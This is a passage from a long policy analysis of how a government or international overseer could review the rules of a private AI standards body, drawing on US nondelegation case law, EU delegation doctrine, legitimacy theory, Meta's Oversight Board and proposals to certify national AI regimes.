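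The reasoning depends heavily on that assurance. The plan stayed in force for another 18 months before the SEC disapproved it. If the plan had become harder to undo each month, leaving it in place could have settled the dispute in OCC's favor whatever the SEC eventually decided.

Article 264 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) requires the Court of Justice to declare an unlawful act void, which normally means treating it as if it had never existed. But the court can also decide which of the act's effects will stand. With a similar power, an AI overseer could annul a testing rule but keep any reliable test results that developers had obtained under it.

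The regime should state that annulling a rule restores the previous one, or let the overseer set a temporary rule. Otherwise, if a standards body replaces a strict test with a weak one and the overseer annuls the weak one, developers might have no duty to test at all, which would be worse than leaving the weak test in force.

Rewriting avoids such gaps but turns the overseer into a rule-maker. FERC can only remand a standard to NERC, while the SEC can amend FINRA's rules itself. The LSB's power falls between these, since it can in certain circumstances direct a regulator to take steps to change its own rules. The Act also allows for the LSB to regulate lawyers itself, and in that role it does not need Schedule 4 approval to change its rules. An AI overseer that could write rules would need someone else to review them, at least when they loosened a safeguard.

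### A model released under an annulled rule

Suppose an AI standards body requires a 60-day test in which biologists try to get dangerous help from a model before its release. The body then replaces this with a one-week automated test and treats the change as ordinary, so it takes effect at once. Two developers run the short test on similar models, and both models pass. One developer offers its model through an online service and keeps the weights on its own computers. The other publishes its weights for anyone to download.

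Ninety days after the releases, the overseer annuls the short test because the body had no evidence that the short test caught what the old one caught. The old rule revives. The consequences depend on the remedy and the type of release.

| Decision | Online service | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Annulment from now on | The service continues, if the rule covers only the moment of release | The copies stay in use |
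| The same, with a duty to retest | The developer runs the 60-day test and restricts or withdraws the model if it fails | The developer runs the test and can warn users, but cannot recall the copies |
| Annulment from the start | The release was unlawful, and the developer can shut the service down | The release was unlawful, but the copies remain |
| Annulment delayed by 60 days | The developer can monitor use in the meantime | Other developers may hurry to publish before the deadline |

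The effect on the online service depends heavily on the old rule's wording. If the rule required a test "before release", reviving it might not affect a model that its developer had already released. If it required a test before "making a model available", it would cover the service every day it ran, and the overseer could demand a retest without declaring any past conduct unlawful. That second wording would also stop the other developer from offering new downloads, but it would not affect copies on other people's computers.

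Annulment works fairly well for a model offered as an online service but hardly at all for one that people can download. As a rough illustration with invented figures, suppose each model would stay in use for 1,000 days and cause an expected harm of 2 units per day, or 2,000 in total. If the overseer's decision shuts down the online service on day 90, it prevents 1,820 units of harm, or 91%. If 95% of the use of the downloadable model continues from existing copies, the same decision prevents only 91 units, or about 5%. Withdrawing an online model does not undo everything, because a user may already have obtained dangerous instructions.

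Annulling the rule from the start adds little here, because it would not recover any released copies and would expose both developers to penalties for following the rule while it was in force. It would be fairer to treat the releases as lawful, require a retest, and penalize only a developer that refuses the retest or hid what it knew about the danger.

It is safer to act before anyone publishes the weights. The change to the testing rule could require prior approval for downloadable models and remain an ordinary rule for online ones. Alternatively, the short test could apply to online services at once and to downloadable weights only after a fixed period, say 60 days, during which the overseer can suspend it. The second option is less burdensome, but it would not protect against a flaw discovered after the 60 days.

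## Legal limits on private rule-makers and their overseers

If a private standards body's ordinary rules take effect at once, a developer may have to obey one before any official has read it. The developer could then argue in an American court that the arrangement is unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), explains that the government may not give a private actor governmental authority without supervising it. Private bodies may still help an agency do its work, so most disputes are about how much supervision is enough.

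### Two coal cases

In 1935 Congress let coal companies set maximum working hours for their whole industry, including companies that had not agreed to them. The limits took effect once the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal and representatives of more than half the miners agreed on them. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), objecting that Congress had given some companies power over others whose interests were often opposed to theirs.

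Congress's next coal law moved the final decision to a federal commission. Boards of private producers proposed minimum prices, and the commission could approve, reject or modify them. The Court upheld this system in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the government's position in a current case, points out that the boards were subordinate to the commission, which determined the prices.

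An AI standards body run by a few large developers could closely resemble the coal producers of 1935. Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy notes in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) that a body for frontier AI might start with only a handful of members, far fewer than FINRA has. In a group that small, a rule that suits most members could easily be aimed at one of the others.

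### Why the horseracing law failed in 2022

The most detailed recent court rulings on private rule-makers concern horse racing. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 put a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of national rules for doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which normally deals with consumer protection and competition, oversees the Authority.

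The law already required prior approval for every rule. The Authority sent a proposed rule to the FTC, which published it for comment and had 60 days to decide. But the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the Act and the FTC's own rules, even if it thought the rule was unwise. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's views.

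In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this arrangement was unconstitutional because the private body made the policy and the agency could not overrule it. An AI overseer that could check only whether a rule followed the correct procedure and was consistent with the statute would have the same problem.

Congress amended the law within weeks, borrowing wording from the securities statute to let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), a law firm's overview, reports that all three appeals courts to consider the amended rulemaking system have found it constitutional.

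The amendment gave the FTC the power to write rules itself, but a designer may not need to give an overseer that much power. Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen’s Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, wrote for the Fifth Circuit that the original defect was the agency's inability to second-guess the Authority's proposals. An overseer that could refuse a rule on its merits and send it back, as FERC can with grid standards, might also have enough control, though the horseracing cases did not test that arrangement.

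### Rules upheld, enforcement disputed

The Authority also enforces its rules, and it can investigate, issue subpoenas, search premises, impose fines and sue for injunctions without the FTC's permission. The FTC can reconsider a penalty from scratch, but the penalty applies in the meantime unless the FTC or its administrative law judge suspends it.

Duncan describes a case in which investigators found two buckets of a banned substance in a veterinarian's trailer two weeks after the ban took effect. He had bought the substance long before the ban, had forgotten it was there and had not tried to use it on a horse. The Authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. An administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

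The appeals courts disagree about whether this system is constitutional.

| Date | Court | Power to make rules | Power to enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Fifth Circuit | Struck down | Not decided |
| 2023 | Sixth Circuit | Upheld as amended | Upheld |
| July 2024 | Fifth Circuit | Upheld as amended | Struck down |
| September 2024 | Eighth Circuit | Upheld | Upheld |
| December 2025 | Sixth Circuit | Upheld again | Upheld again |
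| June 2026 | Fifth Circuit | Upheld again | Struck down again |

The Sixth Circuit reasons that the FTC controls enforcement because it can write rules limiting searches and subpoenas beforehand and reverse any penalty afterward. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) quotes Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton's conclusion that the Authority "lacks the final say" on both rules and enforcement.

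The Fifth Circuit answers that the statute gives these powers to the Authority, so the FTC cannot take them away by writing a rule. It also considers FTC review at the end of a case too late, because investigators have searched the barn by then. If the owner settles, the FTC may never review the case.

FINRA's position is somewhat stronger because the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, remove its directors for cause and revoke its role. The horseracing law gives the FTC none of these powers. The Fifth Circuit expressed no opinion on whether FINRA is constitutional. If Congress creates an AI standards body, it should write the overseer's control over investigations and penalties into the statute, because a court might not let the overseer add that control later.

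The horse owners also relied on *Carter Coal* to argue that industry insiders were regulating their competitors. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument because the law bars several groups with conflicts of interest from the Authority's board, including people with a financial interest in covered horses. The owners' only evidence was the biographies of committee members. The argument would be harder to rebut if a standards body's board included current executives of AI companies.

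### The Supreme Court's part so far

In October 2024 the Supreme Court put the Fifth Circuit's enforcement ruling on hold, according to SCOTUSblog's *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association*. In June 2025 the Court vacated the judgments of all three appeals courts and told them to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which it had just decided.

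That case concerned a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet services. A private company prepares the financial projections that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses to calculate how much each telecom carrier must pay into the fund. The Court found this lawful because the company makes no policy, and the FCC appoints its board, approves its budget and can revise its projections before they have any legal effect.

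Both sides in the horseracing dispute claim support from this ruling. Sauer and colleagues note that the FCC, like the FTC, can review the private body's actions from scratch. The Fifth Circuit thinks the comparison fails because the telecom company only makes recommendations, while the horseracing Authority searches and fines people before the FTC is involved.

By August 28, 2026, three petitions were pending at the Supreme Court. Oklahoma, West Virginia and Louisiana asked the Court in May to overturn the Sixth Circuit's decision. In August, the federal government and the Authority each asked it to overturn the Fifth Circuit's decision. The government wants the Court to hear the Fifth Circuit case and hold the states' petition until it decides that case.

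The law was still in force in most of the country. FBT Gibbons reported in July that the Fifth Circuit had suspended its own ruling and that the Eighth Circuit had not yet issued a new decision. Lawsuits over individual penalties continue. *Fla. Horse Trainer Asks Court To Toss Doping Sanctions* (Minsky, 2026) reports that in October a Florida trainer asked a federal court to throw out his doping sanctions, arguing that he was denied a jury trial and that the Authority exceeded its powers.

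### Alpine and penalties that cannot wait for review

The D.C. Circuit dealt with a similar problem in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). FINRA was using a fast-track procedure to try to expel Alpine, a brokerage firm, and the expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed the merits. Since membership is compulsory, Alpine might have gone out of business before the SEC could rule in its favor.

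The court held that Alpine would probably win on this point. It barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had passed. The ruling was preliminary and let the rest of FINRA's case continue. One judge would have stopped the whole proceeding. Hoefer reports in the Washington Examiner that FINRA later changed its rules and that a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge in April 2026.

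A rule can do as much damage as an expulsion, for instance if it stops a startup from releasing its only model for two months before the overseer annuls the rule. *Alpine* concerned a penalty against one firm, so it does not directly govern general rules, but the startup's lawyers would cite it.

### Can a private rule bind before approval?

None of these rulings settles whether a private body's ordinary rule can bind developers before a government body approves it. All horseracing rules need FTC approval before they take effect, so the courts that upheld the amended system did not have to consider rules that take effect on filing.

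The practical case for letting private experts act quickly is fairly strong. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas makes it in *Move Fast and Delegate Things* (2026). According to the abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the government knows less about AI than the laboratories do, its procedures are too slow or may produce arbitrary decisions, and its institutions are poorly suited to the large investments that the science of testing models needs. Other countries may also be more willing to accept evaluations from an independent system than from one run solely by the US government.

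Frazier considers this a serious but incomplete argument for delegation. He warns that self-regulation has failed repeatedly and faces constitutional barriers that its supporters may not fully acknowledge. The need to act quickly does not by itself give a private body the authority to bind anyone.

The main legal argument against letting private rules take effect immediately comes from the cases that upheld private involvement. In *Sunshine Anthracite*, the commission determined the prices. In *Consumers' Research*, the projections had no legal effect until the FCC decided that they should. When the Fifth Circuit upheld the amended horseracing rules, it relied on the FTC's final say over any rule "before it ever takes effect". Under later annulment, the private body decides first, and developers must comply while the overseer is still deciding.

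Supporters of immediate effect can point to the SEC's immediate track, which has let rules take effect without prior approval for decades. Courts have upheld the securities system several times, but Duncan reads those decisions as resting largely on the SEC's approval of proposed rules and its power to make rules of its own. On that reading, they only partly support a rule that skips approval, though the SEC's power to rewrite the rule afterwards still helps justify it.

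The horseracing cases also partly address timing. The owners complained that the FTC could change a rule only after it was in force, so people might have to obey a bad rule until the FTC fixed it. The Fifth Circuit replied that the FTC could postpone the rule's effective date, and that any remaining problem could wait for a case in which it actually arose. The owners had challenged the law on its face, so they had to show that no application of it could be valid. Sauer and colleagues make a similar argument but also stress that a rule takes effect only after the FTC approves it.

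The second answer would not be available to an AI regime whose rules take effect immediately. The first would be available if the overseer had time to suspend a rule before anyone had to obey it. A challenge to the whole regime might then fail, but a developer that had lost money under an unapproved rule could still win.

The argument against letting a rule take effect immediately seems stronger when the rule makes policy. The Supreme Court said the telecom company was "just doing arithmetic". Similarly, an AI standards body makes hardly any policy when it corrects a cross-reference or replaces a faulty question in an approved test, and a court would probably see little reason to object. Doubling the length of a compulsory safety test, however, is a policy choice that costs developers money.

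### Getting a stricter rule into force quickly

This is awkward for safety because stricter safeguards should usually take effect at once. Developers also have more reason to sue over a stricter rule than a looser one, so the nondelegation doctrine is less likely to stop a looser rule, which may be far more dangerous.

A quick provisional decision by the overseer can reduce this conflict. In the earlier example of a good new security rule, a 90-day wait for approval produced an expected loss of 4,581. If the overseer gave provisional approval within two days, and the permanent harm built up evenly over time, the loss would fall to about 102. The rule would then bind developers on the authority of a government body, which could spend the next few months reviewing it properly.

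Other approaches can achieve most of the same speed. The risk ratings below are inferences from the cases and apply to a rule that adds a duty for developers.

| Route | Who makes the rule binding | Constitutional risk |
|---|---|---|
| It binds on filing | The private body | High |
| It binds after 30 days unless the overseer suspends it | The private body, subject to a veto | Moderate, because no official has to agree |
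| The overseer approves it provisionally within two days | The overseer | Low |
| The overseer approves a range, and the private body chooses within it | Mostly the overseer | Low for technical choices, higher if the range is wide |
| The private body issues it as advice, and it binds after approval | The overseer | Low, but developers may ignore the advice |

The last route has some support in the horseracing litigation. The owners argued that the Authority could avoid FTC review by issuing guidance. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument, partly because the Authority conceded that its guidance does not have the force of law.

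A court could reject a hurried approval for lack of proper examination, as in *Susquehanna*. That is possible even if Legis1, a site that summarizes legal developments, is right that *Consumers' Research* requires only that an agency approve a private recommendation, no matter how readily it does so. A provisional order should therefore give the overseer's own reasons for acting before the full review, and it should expire if the overseer does not finish that review.

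### Voluntary membership

The doctrine restricts what the government may hand over, so it poses much less risk to a standards body that gets all its power from its members' agreement. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article published by George Washington University Law School, favors this kind of arrangement for the near future. It argues that Congress is slow and divided, and that recent Supreme Court decisions have made agency rules easier to challenge. It expects industry bodies to do much of the regulating instead, with rulebooks, audits and sanctions that they enforce through membership, certification and access to markets.

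Such a body could put an ordinary rule into force the same day because its members would have agreed to that procedure when they joined. Hoefer also suggests starting with voluntary membership, noting that Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organization until 1983. He calls compulsory participation the "constitutional hinge".

The article treats antitrust law as the central legal limit on private governance. If five competing AI companies agree not to release a certain kind of model, they may be protecting the public or keeping a rival's product off the market. The article recommends transparent procedures, due process for members and careful limits on the information companies share. These measures should make it easier to distinguish between the two purposes, but they would not guarantee that a court would approve the agreement.

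A voluntary system can also become compulsory in practice. The article suggests that the federal government could link its purchasing to the body's benchmarks. A developer that depends on government contracts might then have little choice but to comply. Congress could later write the system into law and let it override conflicting state rules, and the nondelegation doctrine would then matter again.

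### Making the standards body part of the government

Congress could try to avoid the private nondelegation doctrine by making the standards body part of the government. It might even do so by accident, because courts do not simply accept the label in the statute. Under *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation*, a 1995 Supreme Court case about Amtrak, a corporation counts as governmental if three things are true:

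- the government created it by a special law
- it exists to pursue governmental objectives
- the government keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors

The Fifth Circuit found that the horseracing Authority met none of these conditions. Its founders had incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the Act, and the government appoints none of its directors.

If Congress created an AI standards body and let the president choose most of its board, that would protect the body from industry control, but it would probably count as part of the government. Directors with significant power would then need a constitutionally valid appointment, and the president might be able to dismiss them at will.

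### The president's power over the overseer

Until recently, Congress could protect the heads of many agencies from dismissal. A president could remove an FTC commissioner, for example, only for a cause such as neglect of duty. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court ended this protection on June 29, 2026, by six votes to three. The decision, *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed it.

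According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), presidents can now dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will, not just those of the FTC. The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. It would be risky to assume a new AI overseer could claim the same exception.

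An overseer inside the executive branch can therefore check a private rule-maker, but it offers much less protection against a president who wants a particular result. If the president wanted a safeguard relaxed to help American companies compete, the commissioners who had to approve the change would know that the president could fire them for refusing. A democratic argument for presidential control is that voters can hold a president responsible for a bad decision but cannot remove the directors of a standards body.

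Under these conditions, it matters more whether the overseer's silence counts as approval or refusal. If it counts as refusal, the rule-maker can't loosen a rule without approval, but a president can also block a stricter rule by having the overseer do nothing, and no one has to explain why. The regime could reduce this danger by requiring a written decision by a fixed date and letting the rule-maker, or someone acting for the public, ask a court to enforce the deadline. The overseer would also have to give reasons that a court could examine, as the SEC did when it approved the IEX options market.

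A private standards body has some independence from the president because he does not appoint its directors. But the overseer's control, which makes the body lawful under the nondelegation doctrine, also reduces that independence. The Fifth Circuit counted the SEC's power to remove FINRA's directors as a sign of proper supervision. An AI overseer with a similar power could pressure the standards body, and the president could pressure the overseer. Limiting removal to specific kinds of misconduct, with a hearing and a right of appeal, would make that pressure harder to apply.

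### Europe's limits on discretion

In delegation cases, American courts mostly ask whether a government agency keeps control of the private body. The EU's Court of Justice also asks how much discretion the outside body has.

The leading case is *Meroni v. High Authority* (1958). The High Authority ran the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU. It let two bodies set up under Belgian private law manage a scheme that evened out the price of scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the charges it had to pay under the scheme.

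The court ruled for Meroni. It held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers, as long as a court could review their use against objective criteria. The High Authority could not delegate broad discretion to choose between competing economic goals, because that would transfer responsibility for policy. The private bodies also had to meet the duties that bound the High Authority itself, such as giving reasons for decisions.

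The High Authority had kept the power to refuse approval of the bodies' decisions, but the court did not consider this enough. A regime that relied mainly on an overseer's veto might therefore do better in the United States than under *Meroni*. An EU version would also need to limit what the private body could decide.

In January 2014 the court applied these ideas to a public agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). An EU regulation let ESMA act in an emergency to restrict short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The United Kingdom, then an EU member, argued that this gave the agency too much discretion.

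The court upheld the power. It noted that ESMA, unlike the bodies in *Meroni*, was a public body created by EU lawmakers. The regulation also set tight conditions. ESMA could act only if a threat to the financial system or to orderly markets had effects across borders and national authorities had failed to deal with it adequately. ESMA had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board first. Its measures lapsed after at most three months unless it renewed them, and courts could review them.

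This gives a fairly clear pattern for designing an emergency power over AI rules. Suppose an EU agency could suspend a standards body's rule whenever it considered the rule unwise. A developer could object that the agency was making policy. The power would be easier to defend if the law limited each suspension to three months and allowed it only when tests showed that models passing under the rule could give serious help with a biological attack. But the agency could not then use the power against a danger that lawmakers had failed to describe.

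## Why anyone should accept an overseer that is not a sovereign

Constitutional limits determine whether an overseer may lawfully review a rule, but not whether developers will or should obey the overseer. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane call an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has that right. An AI overseer could have legal authority, normative legitimacy or sociological legitimacy without having the other two.

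| | What it means | How an overseer could have it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A law, treaty or contract gives it power | A statute lets it annul rules, but developers ignore it |
| Compliance | Developers do what it decides | They obey only to keep their government contracts |
| Normative legitimacy | It has the right to rule | It is fair and competent, but few people have heard of it |
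| Sociological legitimacy | People believe it has that right | The public trusts it without knowing that one developer pays for it |

A non-sovereign overseer has only the powers that others give it, as with ICANN's Empowered Community, whose powers come from ICANN's bylaws. It cannot make anyone obey on its own authority, so developers and governments need some reason to accept decisions they dislike.

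### Raz and the overseer that judges better

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Under his "service conception", authority is justified when it helps people act on reasons they already have. First, people must follow those reasons better if they try to obey the authority than if they don't, which Raz calls the normal justification thesis. Second, getting the right answer on the matter in question must be more important than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker who chose better spouses than most people do would still have no authority over whom they marry.

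A developer has a strong reason not to help anyone make a biological weapon, whatever the rules say. Suppose, though, that commercial pressure leads it to decide wrongly in 20 of every 100 cases when it decides alone whether to relax a safety test, while an overseer would be wrong in 10. If the developer obeys only when it agrees with the overseer, it still makes its own 20 mistakes. To make only 10, it must also obey when it disagrees. This is why Raz thinks a legitimate directive should replace a person's own judgement on the matter, rather than count as one more piece of advice.

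Competition gives developers another reason to accept an overseer. Each might prefer to keep an expensive safeguard as long as its rivals keep it too, and an overseer could make that possible by deciding for all of them. But this works only if the rivals obey. Raz accepts that this is why political authority normally needs some real power, which is a problem for a new overseer that still has to earn compliance.

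On Raz's service conception, authority also varies by person and subject. An expert on drugs, for example, may have no reason to defer to the government about whether a drug is safe. A frontier developer could similarly claim to know more than the overseer about how its own models behave. This claim is stronger for a test's error rate than for whether a profitable model is safe enough. The same distinction applies to the weight an overseer gives to a rule-maker's expertise.

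Critics argue that good decisions are not enough to establish authority. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that sound outcomes cannot fully explain why democratic decisions have authority. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* similarly argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. The objection matters for AI because people outside the companies bear much of the risk. An expert panel could improve every developer's decisions and still be unable to show the public who authorized it to decide how much danger is acceptable.

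Gabriela Ramos raises this problem about an industry-run standards body in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, objecting that companies that profit from AI should not be the only ones deciding how much risk societies accept. A follower of Raz could reply that the public has its own reasons to want good decisions, and that an accurate overseer serves those too. But a new overseer has no record of accuracy, and nobody wants to wait for catastrophes to establish one. It could at least publish its judgements on past rule changes whose results are already known, so that outsiders could compare them with the developers' own.

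### Buchanan and Keohane's criteria

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* proposes several criteria for judging whether institutions that work across borders are legitimate. Its position lies between two simpler views, that the consent of states is enough and that a global institution must be as democratic as a state. Buchanan and Keohane consider the first view discredited and the second unrealistic.

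| Criterion | What it would mean for an AI overseer |
|---|---|
| Ongoing consent of democratic states | Democracies can withdraw their consent, and go on giving it |
| Minimal moral acceptability | It does not persistently violate basic human rights |
| Comparative benefit | It achieves something that realistic alternatives would not |
| Institutional integrity | It follows its own procedures and pursues its stated goals |
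| Openness to challenge | Outsiders get enough information to check its work and dispute how it should be accountable |

Buchanan and Keohane argue that a state can sign a treaty without really consenting to it. Their example is the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations that led to the World Trade Organization. Poor countries agreed to the new trade rules, but their consent was merely nominal because the alternatives were so unattractive. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states could keep consent meaningful by periodically reaffirming the founding treaty. An AI treaty could expire after five years unless its members renewed it, though each renewal would give a powerful member a chance to threaten to leave.

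Openness is the hardest criterion for an AI overseer to meet. If it publishes the exact questions it uses to test models for knowledge of biological weapons, developers can train their models to pass, and criminals can learn from the questions. If it publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it approved a weaker test for good reasons. It could publish its reasoning and overall results, and let outside scientists with security clearance check the confidential part. That would probably be enough to settle most disputes about accuracy, but citizens would still have to trust people they did not choose.

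It is also unclear whose consent counts. The criteria give a special role to democracies because their governments answer to voters. An overseer could therefore meet that part of the standard without China's consent but still achieve much less, since Chinese developers would be outside its control. In a later lecture, Keohane adapted the criteria for places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public. This suggests he did not regard them as fixed, but loosening them for AI would make it easier for powerful states to declare a convenient institution legitimate. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010), a critique of the 2006 proposal, describes a growing gap between the power of international institutions and the justification for that power. A new body for AI could widen the gap if governments gave it powers before agreeing on what justified them.

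### Black and the problem of several audiences

In *Constructing and Contesting Legitimacy and Accountability in Polycentric Regulatory Regimes* (2008), the legal scholar Julia Black starts from what people actually accept. She examines fields where many bodies share regulation and none is in charge of all the others. Bernstein's *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non state global governance* (2015) cites her paper among studies of legitimacy in private and mixed public-private systems.

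According to Black, a regulator in such a field depends on several groups that judge it by different standards. Some care whether it follows the law and proper procedure, while others care whether it is fair, gets results, or represents the people it affects. These demands can conflict, so a change that wins over one group may lose another. The regulator can meet some demands, choose which groups matter most, or try to change what people expect of it.

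An AI overseer created in late 2026 would have faced this problem immediately. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. They also wanted states to stay free to add stricter rules. On November 30, Amodei proposed mandatory audits, embedded evaluators and a government power to block training or releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called this regulatory capture. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but companies making many small custom models cannot.

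If the overseer gave three of its nine seats to engineers from frontier developers, its technical decisions might improve and developers might trust it more, but the advocacy groups would see the companies setting their own rules again. Excluding the engineers might satisfy those groups but lead to more technical mistakes. Exempting small models would address Sacks's complaint, but safety advocates would object that people can download these models and remove their safeguards.

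Layered review might help a little, since the groups want different things. Developers could get quick technical updates, and advocacy groups could get public control over the conditions for releasing a model. The groups would then disagree about which rules need approval instead.

Black explains how an overseer wins acceptance, which is different from deserving it. An overseer could become popular with developers by approving everything they wanted, but it would fail Raz's test because obeying it would not improve anyone's decisions. Black's account is more useful than Raz's test when an overseer is accurate but nobody accepts it.

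### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, then called Facebook, published the board's charter in 2019 and put $130 million into a trust to fund the board. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take the money back after an unwelcome decision. Users can appeal to the board when Meta removes a post or leaves one up, and Meta can also refer cases.

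The charter gives the board's conclusions different degrees of force.

| What the board issues | What Meta has to do |
|---|---|
| Decision on a post | Carry it out, unless that could break the law |
| The same decision, for identical posts in a similar context | Apply it if Meta finds this technically and operationally feasible |
| Recommendation attached to a case | Consider it and respond publicly |
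| Advisory opinion on a policy | Consider it and respond publicly |

Changing the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board. Meta therefore can't abolish the board's binding power by rewriting the charter on its own. But it can block any amendment that would give the board more power, and the board depends on Meta for new money once the trust runs low.

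The board used something like remand when it reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts. Facebook suspended him indefinitely in January 2021 and asked the board to review the decision. In May the board upheld the suspension but found that the company's rules did not provide for an indefinite one. Facebook wanted an answer on whether Trump could return, but the board declined to choose a penalty and gave the company six months to set a proportionate one. In June, Facebook set the suspension at two years and published rules for similar cases.

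A Cambodian case from 2023 shows the limit of the board's binding power. The board told Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister, threatened his political opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

Meta has complied well with the board's binding decisions. The board has also made more than 300 recommendations, and it reported in 2025 that Meta had implemented or made progress on about three-quarters of them. But "progress" can mean unfinished work, and the figure gives a clearer notice to users the same weight as a major policy change. The board may also have avoided recommendations that it expected Meta to refuse. Still, the record shows that a company will often follow an overseer it created itself, at least when complying is fairly easy.

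In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct and announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States. Meta's Oversight Board had no power to delay or annul these changes. In April, about three months after the new rules took effect, it criticized the changes, saying Meta had announced them hastily and departed from its normal procedure.

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company's decisions about individual posts, but it can only advise on the company's rules. An AI company that copied this design could let a respected panel reverse individual release decisions and still keep full control over the conditions for release. To create layered review, the charter would have to give the panel a veto over changes to those conditions and prevent the company from amending that veto on its own.

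Raz's account gives Meta some reason to obey the board, because its members don't depend on advertising revenue and may judge some posts more fairly than Meta would. It is harder to explain why the billions of people who use Meta's services should accept a body whose charter they had no part in adopting. The board's published reasoning lets them dispute its decisions, which helps, but they can't replace its members. An AI company's panel would have even less to offer people who don't use the company's products but could still be harmed by a dangerous release.

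### Certifying national regimes

An international overseer would rest on the consent of states. Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose one that certifies countries, not companies. It would work roughly as follows:

1. States create an International AI Organization, which sets minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. Each state writes and enforces its own rules for developers on its territory.
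3. The organization checks whether those rules and their enforcement meet the standards, and certifies the state if they do.
4. Participating states ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states. They could also stop exporting specialized chips and other inputs to those states.

The organization would not need its own police, because its members' customs officers would enforce its decisions. Trager and colleagues take the idea from civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering, where international bodies check how well states apply common standards. States would also keep control of inspections inside their companies, which makes the proposal easier to accept than an international inspectorate with access to every laboratory.

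Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a related scheme that relies mainly on chips. States without a certified regime for frontier AI could not import advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each item covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls nuclear exports, has between six and 59 manufacturers. He accepts that the plan would be much weaker if developers needed far less computing power or could spread training over many locations. The plan also gives the least leverage over the states that control the chip supply.

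Market access has a similar weakness, because it works only if enough large markets take part. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country gains $5 billion a year from lax AI rules and exports $20 billion a year in goods that the ban could cover. If the participating states buy 10% of those exports, the country loses $2 billion by staying out, which is less than it gains, so it will probably stay out. If they buy half, it loses $10 billion and has good reason to join. The break-even point is 25%. It would therefore be hard to start such a regime without the United States, China or the EU.

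Consent becomes weaker as the incentive grows. A small country with no frontier developer might have to choose between adopting rules that others wrote and losing its main export market. It would then be signing much as poor countries did in the Uruguay Round. *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (Mail & Guardian, 2026) argues that most countries in Africa and the wider Global South use frontier models without producing them, yet may bear a disproportionate share of the risks. A certification body could give these countries votes on the standards and, as long as they had no frontier developers to supervise, certify them through a short procedure.

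In layered-review terms, the certifier would review a state's rules but could not annul them. If a certified state weakened its test for dangerous models, the certifier could withdraw the certificate, but the weaker test would remain law there. The certifier might also hesitate to start a trade war over one bad rule. Its threat would be more believable if the response were graded, for example with a public warning, then a year of closer monitoring, then a ban on chip exports.

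Prior approval would be possible only if states agreed to notify the organization before loosening certain rules and to wait for its answer. Few parliaments would like that, but states might accept it for a short list of rules, such as the conditions for publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, where a mistake in one country could harm all the others.

### Calls for an international body in autumn 2026

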